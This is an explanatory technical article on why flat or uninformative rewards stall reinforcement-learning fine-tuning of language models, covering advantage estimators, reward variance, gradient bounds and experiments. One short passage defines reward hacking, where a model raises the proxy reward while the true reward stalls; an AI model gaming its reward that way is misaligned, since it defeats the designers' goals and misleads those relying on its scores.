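# Flat and uninformative rewards in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

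## How a reward becomes a change in the model

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, write in a way that people prefer, and solve math and programming problems. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers.

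Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning makes an answer more likely when its reward exceeds the typical reward for the model's answers to the same prompt. The rewards must therefore differ between answers, and the differences must track quality. A reward that lacks these properties is flat or uninformative, and training on it can stall or drift even if the reward ranks the answers correctly. These problems follow from how a single training step is calculated.

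### One training step

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning.

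At each step, the current policy samples several answers to each prompt in a batch. The answers to one prompt form a group. The scoring procedure assigns every answer a reward, and the algorithm turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting a baseline, roughly the reward expected on that prompt. An optimizer then changes the model's weights to raise the probability of answers with positive advantages and lower the probability of answers with negative ones. The changed policy samples the answers for the next step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, samples 64 answers to each question, limits each answer to 1,024 tokens, and makes one update after each round of sampling.

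The reward is usually a single number for the whole answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, contrasts this with classical reinforcement learning, where a program that balances a pole on a cart, for example, receives a reward after every move, and each move changes the situation it faces next. In the standard setup for language models, the prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the complete answer counts as one action, and the episode ends there. A mistake in the middle of a long solution therefore gets the same score as the sound reasoning around it.

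### Where the score comes from

One source of scores is a reward model, a second model that learns from human preferences. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links these choices to scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b at

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

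A gap of 2 points between the scores corresponds to a preference probability of about 88%, and a gap of 0.1 to about 52.5%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) over all the pairs, where a is the response people preferred. The reward model is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

The loss contains only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave it unchanged. Preference data alone therefore do not determine a unique reward function, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. To make it unique, one has to fix the score of some reference answer. A score of 0.7 from a reward model is thus meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

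The other common source is a verifiable reward, which a program computes by a rule. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used about the simplest possible rule for mathematics problems, scoring an answer 1 if it contains the correct final result and 0 otherwise. Unit tests can check code in the same way, and a theorem prover can check formal proofs. Such a score has an absolute meaning, but a two-valued rule doesn't distinguish between correct answers or between wrong ones.

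Both kinds of score are proxy rewards. They stand in for the true reward, which is the quality the designers want but can usually measure only indirectly. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and a program can pass every test and still contain a fault that the tests do not cover.

### The objective

Training aims to maximize the average reward, usually less a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

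J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y from the current policy π. The policy at the start of this stage is π₀, which often comes from supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a given prompt is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under π₀. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

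The main reason for the penalty is that a reward model learns from a limited range of answers, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves far from them. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier removes this concern. They set β to zero, which also saves the memory and computation that π₀ would need during training. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets β to zero for rule-based rewards.

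For β above zero the objective has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues derive from the theory of choice. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The effect of a reward difference therefore depends on its size relative to β. When β is 0.04, scoring 0.01 higher than another answer multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other's by e^0.25, or about 1.28, and scoring 0.1 higher multiplies it by about 12. If every answer to a prompt scores the same, the exponential factors cancel and the best policy for that prompt is the starting model, whether that score is 0.2 or 0.9.

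### From rewards to advantages

No one can compute this solution directly for a language model, because the sum over all possible answers is far too large. Training approaches it in small steps along the gradient, the direction in the space of weights in which the objective rises fastest. For the reward term and a single prompt the gradient is

∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)].

The vector ∇log π(y|x) points in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the answer y. The formula weights each of these vectors by the answer's reward and averages them over the policy's answers. In practice, the algorithm estimates this average from the answers in the group.

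Subtracting a baseline b from every reward doesn't change the average gradient. The average of b · ∇log π(y|x) equals b times the gradient of the sum of all answer probabilities, and since that sum is always 1, its gradient is zero. The baseline makes the estimate less noisy, so algorithms use the advantage, r − b, as the weight. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review that touches on this kind of training, several popular algorithms differ mainly in how they define the weights. Four of them recur in the literature on flat rewards.

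- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. The advantage at each token is roughly the reward obtained minus this prediction. PPO also clips its updates, which limits how far one round can move a token's probability.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) needs no value model. As Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Back to Basics*, the baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other answers in its group.
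- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipping.
- Dr. GRPO, the variant that Liu and colleagues proposed, subtracts the group mean without the division. It also drops GRPO's practice of dividing each answer's contribution by its length. Its advantages equal those of RLOO multiplied by (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers, a constant that the learning rate can absorb.

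If all four answers in a group score 0.7, the mean of the group and the mean of any three answers are both 0.7, so RLOO and Dr. GRPO give every answer an advantage of zero. GRPO would divide zero by zero, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, so its advantages are also zero. PPO differs because its baseline comes from a value model that may be wrong. If the value model predicts 0.6 throughout, all four answers receive an advantage of 0.1. But an advantage that is the same for every answer acts like a constant baseline. Its effect averages to zero over the answers the policy might have sampled, so it contributes only sampling noise to any one step.

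Now let the scores be 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every method separates the two halves of the group.

| Method | Advantages for 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | Advantages for 0, 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | all equal; zero if the value model predicts 0.7 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 if the value model predicts 0.5 |
| RLOO | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.67, −0.67, +0.67, +0.67 |
| GRPO | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
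| Dr. GRPO | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |

(The GRPO values use a standard deviation of 0.5, from dividing by the number of answers. Software that divides by one less than that number gets 0.58, and advantages of about 0.87 in size.)

The second group pushes the model towards the two answers that scored 1 and away from the two that scored 0. The first group's rewards give no direction, although their average is higher. If there is a KL penalty, it can still pull the model back towards the starting model on the first group, because GRPO adds the penalty to the loss separately from the advantages.

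### Reward variance

The difference between the two groups is one of spread, and the measure of spread is the reward variance. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for one prompt as the variance of the reward over answers that the policy samples:

Var[r] = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])²] = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²].

In the second form, y and y′ are independent samples from the model, so the quantity is half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers. Its square root is the reward standard deviation. Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) that when this standard deviation is small for a prompt, the gradient for that prompt must also be small.

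With a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of success. It peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and is just under 0.01 at a rate of 1%. Reward variance therefore depends on the model as well as the reward. The same test on the same problem can give one model's answers a mix of scores and nearly all of another's the same score. Variance also depends on scale, since doubling every reward quadruples it, so comparing the variance of two reward models requires putting their scores on a common scale. A group of sampled answers gives only an estimate of the variance, and the estimate is rough when the group is small.

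In work on reinforcement learning, "variance" more often refers to the variance of gradient estimates than to the variance of rewards. The variance of gradient estimates is how much the estimated gradient would change if the policy sampled a fresh set of answers. Ahmadian and colleagues use "variance reduction" in this sense. Reducing this variance is generally desirable because it makes each step more reliable, and it does not involve making the rewards more alike.

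The gradient estimate can vary even when the reward variance is zero. In the example of four scores of 0.7, suppose every answer the model might give to the prompt scores 0.7, and the algorithm uses no baseline. The reward variance and the true gradient are then both zero. Each sampled answer still adds its own direction to the estimate with weight 0.7, so the estimate depends on which answers are sampled. Subtracting a baseline of 0.7 removes this variation but does not change the reward variance. A larger group reduces the variation by averaging, but it cannot create differences between the scores.

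### Uninformative rewards and reward hacking

A reward can be uninformative because the differences between scores are too small, as when a reward model gives four answers of quite different quality 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703. Even if the order is correct, the advantages before any rescaling are at most 0.002 in size. The scores may also be saturated, meaning they sit at one end of the scale and no longer separate the answers. A rule that checks only for a complete proof gives 0 to both a proof with one faulty line and a page of nonsense, and 1 to both a clumsy solution and an elegant one. Whether the differences are too small or the scores are saturated, small changes to the policy barely change the expected reward, and researchers call this a flat landscape.

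The remaining possibility is that the rewards differ only because of noise. Two equally good answers may score 0.68 and 0.74 because an incidental difference in wording affected the reward model. The advantages are then nonzero, so the weights change, but in a direction unrelated to quality, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can enlarge the change. Noise also adds to the reward variance, so although low variance is a sign of trouble, high variance does not show that the scores are useful.

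Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the model's behaviour raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. The answers still receive different scores, but those scores steer training towards something the designers did not want.

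## Why the gradient vanishes when sampled answers score alike

The gradient is small when a policy's likely answers score alike, no matter how much better some unlikely answer would score. The relationship can be worked out exactly for a prompt with two possible answers, and a looser bound extends it to language models.

### Two possible answers

Suppose the policy gives answer A with probability p and answer B with probability 1 − p, and A scores D points more than B. A single weight θ controls the choice through the log-odds, θ = log(p / (1 − p)). The expected reward is B's score plus pD. A small increase in θ raises p at the rate p(1 − p), so the gradient of the expected reward is

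dE[r]/dθ = p(1 − p)D.

The reward variance is p(1 − p)D², so the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) · D. The gradient therefore equals the standard deviation times √(p(1 − p)). This factor is at most 0.5, so the gradient is at most half the standard deviation.

The gradient can be small because the policy rarely samples the better answer, or because the two scores are close together.

| Case | p | D | Reward standard deviation | Gradient |
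|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers equally likely, scores far apart | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Better answer rare | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0995 | 0.0099 |
| Scores compressed | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

Rarity makes the gradient about 25 times smaller in this example, and compression makes it 100 times smaller. The two cases also differ in what each sampled answer contributes to the gradient estimate, which is its advantage times the derivative of its log-probability. With compressed scores and an exact baseline, every A and every B contributes 0.0025, so the estimate is tiny but has no noise. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would fix this completely, as long as the small difference in score reflects a real difference in quality.

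When the better answer, A, appears only once in a hundred samples, each A contributes 0.98 to the signal and each B contributes 0.0001, so almost all of the signal comes from the rare A samples. A group of eight answers contains no A about 92% of the time, and larger rewards don't change how often this happens.

The formula is symmetric in p, so the gradient is also 0.0099 when p is 0.99. At that point the policy can gain only 0.01 more expected reward, compared with 0.99 when p is 0.01. A small gradient therefore does not show whether a policy has nearly finished learning or has barely started.

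### Plateaus in earlier theory

In the same example, supervised fine-tuning on the right answer, A, maximizes log p, whose gradient with respect to θ is 1 − p. At p = 0.01 this is 0.99, a hundred times the reward gradient. The reward gradient is smaller by a factor of p because the policy has to produce the right answer before a reward can reinforce it, whereas supervised training provides that answer at every step.

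*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) compares REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with supervised learning on bandits, problems in which the learner makes one choice and receives a reward at once. For a task with success rate J, the gradient is proportional to J(1 − J) with REINFORCE and to 1 − J with supervised learning.

Their main interest was in tasks that share weights. In their smallest example there are two tasks, each with two possible actions, and one shared weight raises the success rate on one task while lowering it on the other. When training follows the exact gradient of the total reward, the first success rate changes at the rate

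2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂).

If the policy succeeds 5% of the time on the first task and 30% on the second, the first term is about 0.0045 and the second about 0.0100. The policy gets worse at the first task while it learns the second. It then has to learn the first task from an even lower success rate, where the gradient is close to zero, so total performance plateaus.

About 20% of simulations that started from low performance passed through a plateau where the rate of progress fell to 0.00001 or less. With eight tasks, runs went through several plateaus, each taking exponentially longer to leave than the one before. The plateaus went away when Schaul and colleagues gave each task its own weights or trained with supervision. A language model in training uses nearly all the same weights for every prompt, so progress on easy prompts might push hard ones into a flat region in the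 same way, but the exact results cover only these small problems.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed a choice among any number of actions. The policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The gradient for the logit of action a is

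π(a) · (r(a) − E[r]),

the action's probability times its advantage. A rare action thus gets a small push even when its advantage is large.

With exact gradients, training eventually finds the best action. The shortfall in expected reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/(c²t), where t is the number of steps and c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If c is 0.01, the factor 1/c² is 10,000.

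In one example, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 came close to the optimum within 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, training needed more than 7,000 steps to escape from the second-best action. This is because, by the formula above, the first step from the worse starting point raises the logit of the second-best action about 4.4 times as much as that of the best one. Once the second-best action dominates, the gradient is small both because the best action is rare and because its reward is only 0.1 higher.

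In a second paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020), Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved that this sensitivity to the starting point is unavoidable when training maximizes an expected reward under softmax. The problem can be worse with long sequences of decisions, where softmax policy gradient can take exponential time or longer to come within a fixed distance of the optimum, according to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023).

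Most of this work concerns policies that put nearly all their probability on one action. A language model seldom puts that much probability on one whole answer, because it can word the same answer in many ways. In 2023 Razin and colleagues argued that the older condition therefore has limited relevance to language models. They proved a broader condition, under which the gradient vanishes even if the policy spreads its probability over millions of answers, as long as nearly all of them earn the same reward.

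### The bound for language models

Let s be the reward standard deviation for one prompt, with rewards between −1 and 1. The theorem of Razin and colleagues is

‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3).

L is the maximum answer length in tokens. The Jacobian term γ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to changes in its weights, taking the maximum over all positions and all possible beginnings of an answer. The right-hand side goes to zero as s does.

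The proof divides the answers into those whose reward lies within some distance c of the mean and those further away. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distant answers have a combined probability of at most s²/c², and they add at most 4Lγs²/c² to the size of the gradient. The other answers have rewards so close together that their contributions nearly cancel, leaving at most 2Lγc. Setting c to s^(2/3) makes the two parts add up to the bound.

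The exponent of 2/3 is a by-product of this method. A shorter argument starts by subtracting the mean reward as a baseline, which leaves the gradient unchanged. Each answer then contributes at most 2Lγ times the distance of its reward from the mean, and that distance is at most s on average. The resulting bound, 2Lγs, is tighter and proportional to s, as in the two-answer example. For answers of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.01, the published bound is about 28γ and the simpler one is 2γ.

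Both bounds are upper limits, so a high standard deviation does not guarantee a large gradient. γ is also hard to compute for a real model, so neither bound gives a threshold below which a prompt is useless.

Softmax limits how much one sampled answer can contribute to the gradient. For each token, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 at the chosen token and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of all the token probabilities. The absolute values of its entries add up to at most 2, however unlikely the token was, so a rare answer's contribution can't grow large enough to offset how seldom it is sampled. If p itself were the trainable weight in the two-answer example, the gradient would be D for every value of p, which would still be small when the scores are compressed.

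*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives a related bound for tasks with three outcomes: a success that scores 1, a fallback that scores c, and an error that scores 0. If one outcome has probability q, the gradient is at most G(1 − q), where G is an upper bound on how strongly the weights can affect the log-probability of any outcome. A policy that produces the same outcome 99% of the time therefore has a gradient of at most 0.01G, whether that outcome is a success, a fallback, or an error.

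The mean reward does not appear in any of these bounds, so a prompt can be flat even when its mean reward is far below the best possible.

PPO maximizes a clipped objective instead of the plain expected reward, but Razin and colleagues showed that the two objectives have similar gradients. The gradients differ by at most 12Lγ/δ times the total variation distance between the current policy and the policy that generated the samples, where δ is the clipping threshold. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. This distance is zero at the start of each round of updates and usually stays small, so the PPO gradient vanishes too. Razin and colleagues proved a similar result for the variant of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping.

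Adam, the usual optimizer, only partly solves the problem. It divides the update for each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, but it works on the gradient of the whole batch. If one prompt contributes a gradient of size 0.25 and another 0.0025, the first still has a hundred times the influence after rescaling. If every prompt in the batch had equally compressed scores, Adam could restore much of the step size, but it would also enlarge the sampling noise, and any KL penalty would still outweigh the compressed reward.

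### The experiments with GPT-2 and T5

Razin and colleagues looked for flat prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They used GPT-2 for two datasets and T5-base for the other five, both small by today's standards. For six datasets the reward was a formula measuring overlap with reference texts, and for the IMDB film reviews it was a learned sentiment classifier. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,000 training prompts per dataset to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the reward. They then trained the models with PPO and Adam, and separately with supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers.

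Three datasets had a noticeable number of prompts where rewards were low and barely varied between sampled answers: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), ToTTo (one-sentence descriptions of tables) and CommonGen (sentences that use given words). On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, the pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task. Its outputs varied, but nearly all scored badly.

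| Dataset | Training reward at the start | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| IWSLT 2017 (translation) | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| DailyDialog (conversation) | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

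Reinforcement learning fell well short of supervised fine-tuning on the three affected datasets. It did better than supervised fine-tuning on three of the other four. On NarrativeQA, it left the model slightly worse than at the start.

The pattern also appears among prompts within a dataset. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and how much its mean reward changed was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On ToTTo, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. On IMDB, both were 0.72, because most prompts with a low standard deviation already had high rewards, which left little for either method to improve. NLPO, a variant of PPO designed for language, gave similar results.

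These correlations have another possible explanation. A language model has so many possible outputs that a few samples give a poor estimate of the gradient. The prompts with little spread might be hard because the policy never finds a good answer, not because of the true gradient.

### Tests with exact gradients

To separate the two explanations, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with at most ten labels. With so few possible outputs, they could look up the reward of every label and calculate the gradient exactly, which ruled out insufficient sampling as the cause.

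The researchers first trained each model to treat several labels as correct for the same example. These were five of the ten labels for handwritten digits and for small photographs, and three of the six for sentence pairs. The model learned to divide its probability roughly evenly among these labels. For the second stage, the researchers chose one label per example as correct and gave it a reward of 1, while every other label received −1. In 10% of the examples, the new correct label was outside the original set. The model put nearly all of its probability on labels that scored −1 in these examples, so the reward standard deviation was small.

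Reinforcement learning quickly learned the other 90% of examples but failed to reach a high reward on this 10% in a reasonable time, even though the second stage lasted 5,000 passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning soon reached the maximum reward on both groups. The same happened with a simple network, an image network (ResNet18) and a small language model (BERT-mini). Plain gradient descent did even worse than Adam, and changing the learning rate did not noticeably help.

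In another version, incorrect labels scored 0.5 instead of −1, so the affected examples started with an average reward of about 0.5. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on them, as expected, because the bounds on the gradient do not depend on the average reward.

So a vanishing gradient is enough to stall training even when the policy has perfect information about every possible output. The tests provide less evidence about compressed scores, because the problem in the classification tasks, and on most of the affected prompts in GRUE, was that the model hardly ever gave the better answer.

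### How much longer training takes

For a simplified model, Razin and colleagues also calculated how the delay depends on the initial standard deviation s. The model is a linear classifier, the inputs are at right angles to one another so that learning one does not affect the others, and training follows the exact gradient in infinitesimally small steps. They considered an example that the model misclassifies at the start, with equal probability on all the wrong labels. The time until the correct label becomes the most likely one is

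- at least proportional to 1/s² for reinforcement learning
- at most proportional to log(1/s) for supervised fine-tuning.

In the two-answer example, suppose D is 1 and θ follows the gradient continuously at a rate equal to the gradient's size. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 then takes about 108 units of time with the reward gradient and 5.6 with the supervised gradient. Starting from p = 0.001, the times are about 1,013 and 7.9. The tenfold drop in initial probability makes reinforcement learning take about nine times as long but adds only 2.3 units to supervised training.

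Compression simply slows learning. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 13 units of time with D = 1, and 100 times as long with D = 0.01.

A small gradient at the start does not prove that a real language model will train slowly, since the gradient might grow quickly after a few steps. In 2025, Razin and colleagues supplied the missing proof with a lower bound on training time that covers language models in general. The next section describes this bound.

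### Remedies tested in 2023

Razin and colleagues tried three common adjustments on the affected datasets. They raised the learning rate, which makes every step larger. They raised the sampling temperature, a constant that divides the logits, to even out the probabilities. They also added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more widely. For comparison, they ran supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The results for NarrativeQA were as follows.

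| Training | Test reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.116 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.020, 0.048, 0.012 |
| Temperature 1.5, 2 or 2.5 (default 1) | 0.118, 0.104, 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus 0.01, 0.1 or 1 (default 0) | 0.113, 0.019, 0.013 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.537 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.544 |

None of the adjustments raised the training reward above the default, and the best test result, 0.118, is no real improvement. Results on ToTTo and CommonGen were similar.

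A higher learning rate fails for the same reason as Adam. It enlarges the steps for all prompts equally, so the flat prompts still contribute a negligible share of the update. Raising the sampling temperature would work well in the two-answer example because the only alternative to the common answer is the better one. A temperature of 2 would raise the better answer's probability from 0.01 to about 0.09. In a language model, nearly all the alternatives are bad, so a higher temperature mostly produces more varied bad answers. The gradient may then no longer be zero, but it is unlikely to point towards good answers.

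The failure of the entropy bonus is more surprising, because Mei and colleagues proved that it makes the error shrink exponentially with the number of steps t instead of as 1/t. However, the guaranteed rate depends on the probability of the least likely action. If each complete answer counts as an action, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 100 tokens allow about 10^470 answers. The least likely answer then has a probability of at most about 10^−470, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. The bonus also changes the objective, so the best policy no longer puts all its probability on the best answer.

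The jump from 0.116 to 0.544 overstates how much supervised fine-tuning helped the reinforcement learning that followed, because supervised fine-tuning alone reached 0.537 on the test set. On the training set, reinforcement learning raised the reward from about 0.493 to 0.537, a clear gain but a modest part of the total.

Runs with a much smaller supervised phase give better evidence. The NarrativeQA model was trained on 1% of the labelled inputs for 40% of the usual supervised steps, which left it noticeably behind the fully fine-tuned model. After reinforcement learning, it reached 96% of the training reward it achieved with the full supervised phase. Far fewer prompts had a near-zero reward standard deviation after the brief supervised phase than before it.

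These results fit the two-answer formula, in which raising the good answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the gradient from 0.0099 to 0.09. Supervised examples can therefore increase the gradient substantially without making the good answer dominant.

### Natural policy gradient

Another theoretical remedy is natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its weights. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the answer distribution is to changes in the weights. In the two-answer example, the matrix is the single number p(1 − p). Dividing the gradient by it leaves D, so the policy learns a rare answer as fast as a common one, but the update is still small when the two answers' scores are close together.

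The matrix has one row and one column for each of the model's weights. For a model with one billion weights, it would have 10^18 entries and take up about two million terabytes at two bytes per entry. Razin and colleagues (2025) consider inverting it impractical for large language models. Even an exact inverse would not help with a group in which the better answer never appears, because the sampled rewards contain no information about that answer.

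### Evidence from later models

The 2023 study left open whether its findings would hold for larger models and for rewards learned from human feedback. The 2025 study partly answers this, using Pythia and Llama-3.2 language models of up to about 3 billion weights and reward models of up to 8 billion. The reward variance at the start of training correlated closely with how fast the training reward rose. These models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

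*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) examined the extreme case on a synthetic graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Four methods, including Dr. GRPO and two that estimate the value of intermediate steps, received no reward during training and ended with a success rate of zero. The two step-level methods had about five times as much training time as the others. All four methods learned to solve the task in a setting where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time. The true gradient and the lack of successful samples could each explain the failure in the zero-reward setting, and the experiment does not separate them.

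More recent work changes the objective so that prompts with low success rates count for more. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes such a method, MaxRL, for rewards of 0 or 1. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) introduces a family of methods that runs from REINFORCE to MaxRL and gives the exact weighting at the MaxRL end. For groups of M answers, the average update is the gradient of the success rate p multiplied by

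(1 − (1 − p)^(M−1)) / p.

In the two-answer example with D = 1 and p = 0.01, this raises the average gradient from 0.0099 to 0.067 for groups of 8 and to 0.46 for groups of 64. As the groups grow, the average gradient approaches 1 − p, the supervised gradient. The weighting cancels the factor of p that makes learning from rare successes slow, provided the groups are large enough to contain a success.

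In tests on mazes and on grade-school math problems with a model of 360 million weights, models trained with MaxRL produced at least one correct answer for a larger share of the training problems than models trained with GRPO or RLOO. Under all three methods, a prompt still contributes nothing to the update if its group contains no correct answer.

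## Reward models that rank well but teach slowly

A policy that regularly produces good answers may still learn slowly if the reward model scores them barely higher than bad ones. The usual benchmarks for reward models, such as RewardBench, do not detect this problem. They contain pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and they measure ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 counts the same as a pair scored 0.501 and 0.500, so ranking accuracy does not measure the size of the gaps.

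Very small gaps between scores occur in practice. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) gives examples from image generation in which two widely used reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, assign nearly identical scores to different images made from the same prompt.

### An example with four answers

Suppose a policy chooses among four answers, W, X, Y and Z, each with its own logit and a probability of 1/4. The answers' true rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table compares training on the true reward with training on three reward models, using exact gradients and no KL penalty.

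| Scores used in training | W | X | Y | Z | Ranking accuracy | Reward variance | Initial rate of gain in true reward | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.0125 | Z |
| Compressed | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 100% | 0.000125 | 0.000625 | Z |
| Lower answers jumbled | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 67% | 0.065 | 0.00875 | Z |
| Wrong answer on top | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 83% | 0.10 | 0.015 | Y |

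The compressed scores rank every pair correctly, but training on them takes 20 times as long as training on the true reward. The jumbled scores rank two of the six pairs incorrectly, yet at the start of training they raise the true reward 14 times as fast as the compressed scores do.

Training on the reward model in the last row makes even faster early progress than training on the true reward, because the model's gaps are wide and mostly in the right direction. But it eventually puts all the probability on Y, which has a true reward of only 0.6. This reward model would therefore do better than the true reward in a short run but worse in a long one.

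When the answers are equally likely, as here, the initial rate equals

¼ × (correlation between training scores and true rewards) × (standard deviation of training scores) × (standard deviation of true rewards).

Training speed therefore depends on both the reward's agreement with the true reward and the spread of its scores. The jumbled scores are more spread out than the true reward, but some of the differences between them favor the worse response, so training on them is slower than training on the true reward.

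A reward model can also have a wide range of scores overall but be flat for a particular policy. It might score gibberish at 0 and an expert's answer at 1, but everything the policy writes between 0.50 and 0.53. Benchmark pairs that compare expert answers with gibberish would then show large gaps that never occur in training.

### Three theorems on training time

Razin and colleagues proved three general results of this kind in 2025. All three assume that training follows the exact gradient in infinitesimally small steps and that rewards lie between −1 and 1.

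The first is a lower bound on training time. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, and let g be the desired gain in expected reward on some prompt. The time to reach that gain is at least

t ≥ C / (8 · L² · γ² · V^(1/3)).

As in the gradient bound in the previous section, L is the answer length and γ is the Jacobian term, but γ is now the largest value reached during training. C is the smaller of 1 − e^(−g/9) and 1 − e^(−7/(3β)), where β is the KL coefficient. With no KL penalty, only the first expression applies.

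The bound holds for the gain in any reward, including the true reward, because low variance keeps the policy itself from moving. The proof extends the earlier gradient bound by showing that the objective's higher derivatives also shrink with the variance, so a small gradient cannot grow quickly.

The bound is only a loose estimate of training time. In the two-answer example, compressing the scores a hundredfold makes training take 100 times as long, but the variance falls by a factor of 10,000, which raises the lower bound only about 22 times. In theory, γ could also grow enough during training to offset a low variance, although Razin and colleagues saw no sign of this in their experiments.

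The other two theorems cover only tabular policies, in which every complete answer to every prompt has its own logit. In such a policy, raising the probability of one answer has no special effect on similar answers, unlike in a real language model.

The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by g. For example, the model can rank every answer correctly but keep all the scores between 0 and 1/T, with T as large as necessary. The theorem also shows that a reward model with almost no accuracy can be fast. This model gives one very good answer a score of 1 and all the others much lower scores, in the reverse of the correct order. If there are n possible answers, its accuracy is at most 2/n, or 0.2% for 1,000 answers. As long as any KL penalty is small, the time it needs is at most proportional to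 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good answer.

This fast model misranks nearly every pair of answers but ranks the right answer first. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, and there too the fast model ranks a good answer first. The theorem therefore proves that accuracy alone does not determine speed, but it does not imply that accurate reward models tend to be slow.

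The size of the gaps between scores matters in training because training uses the scores as weights. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so only the order of the scores matters. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

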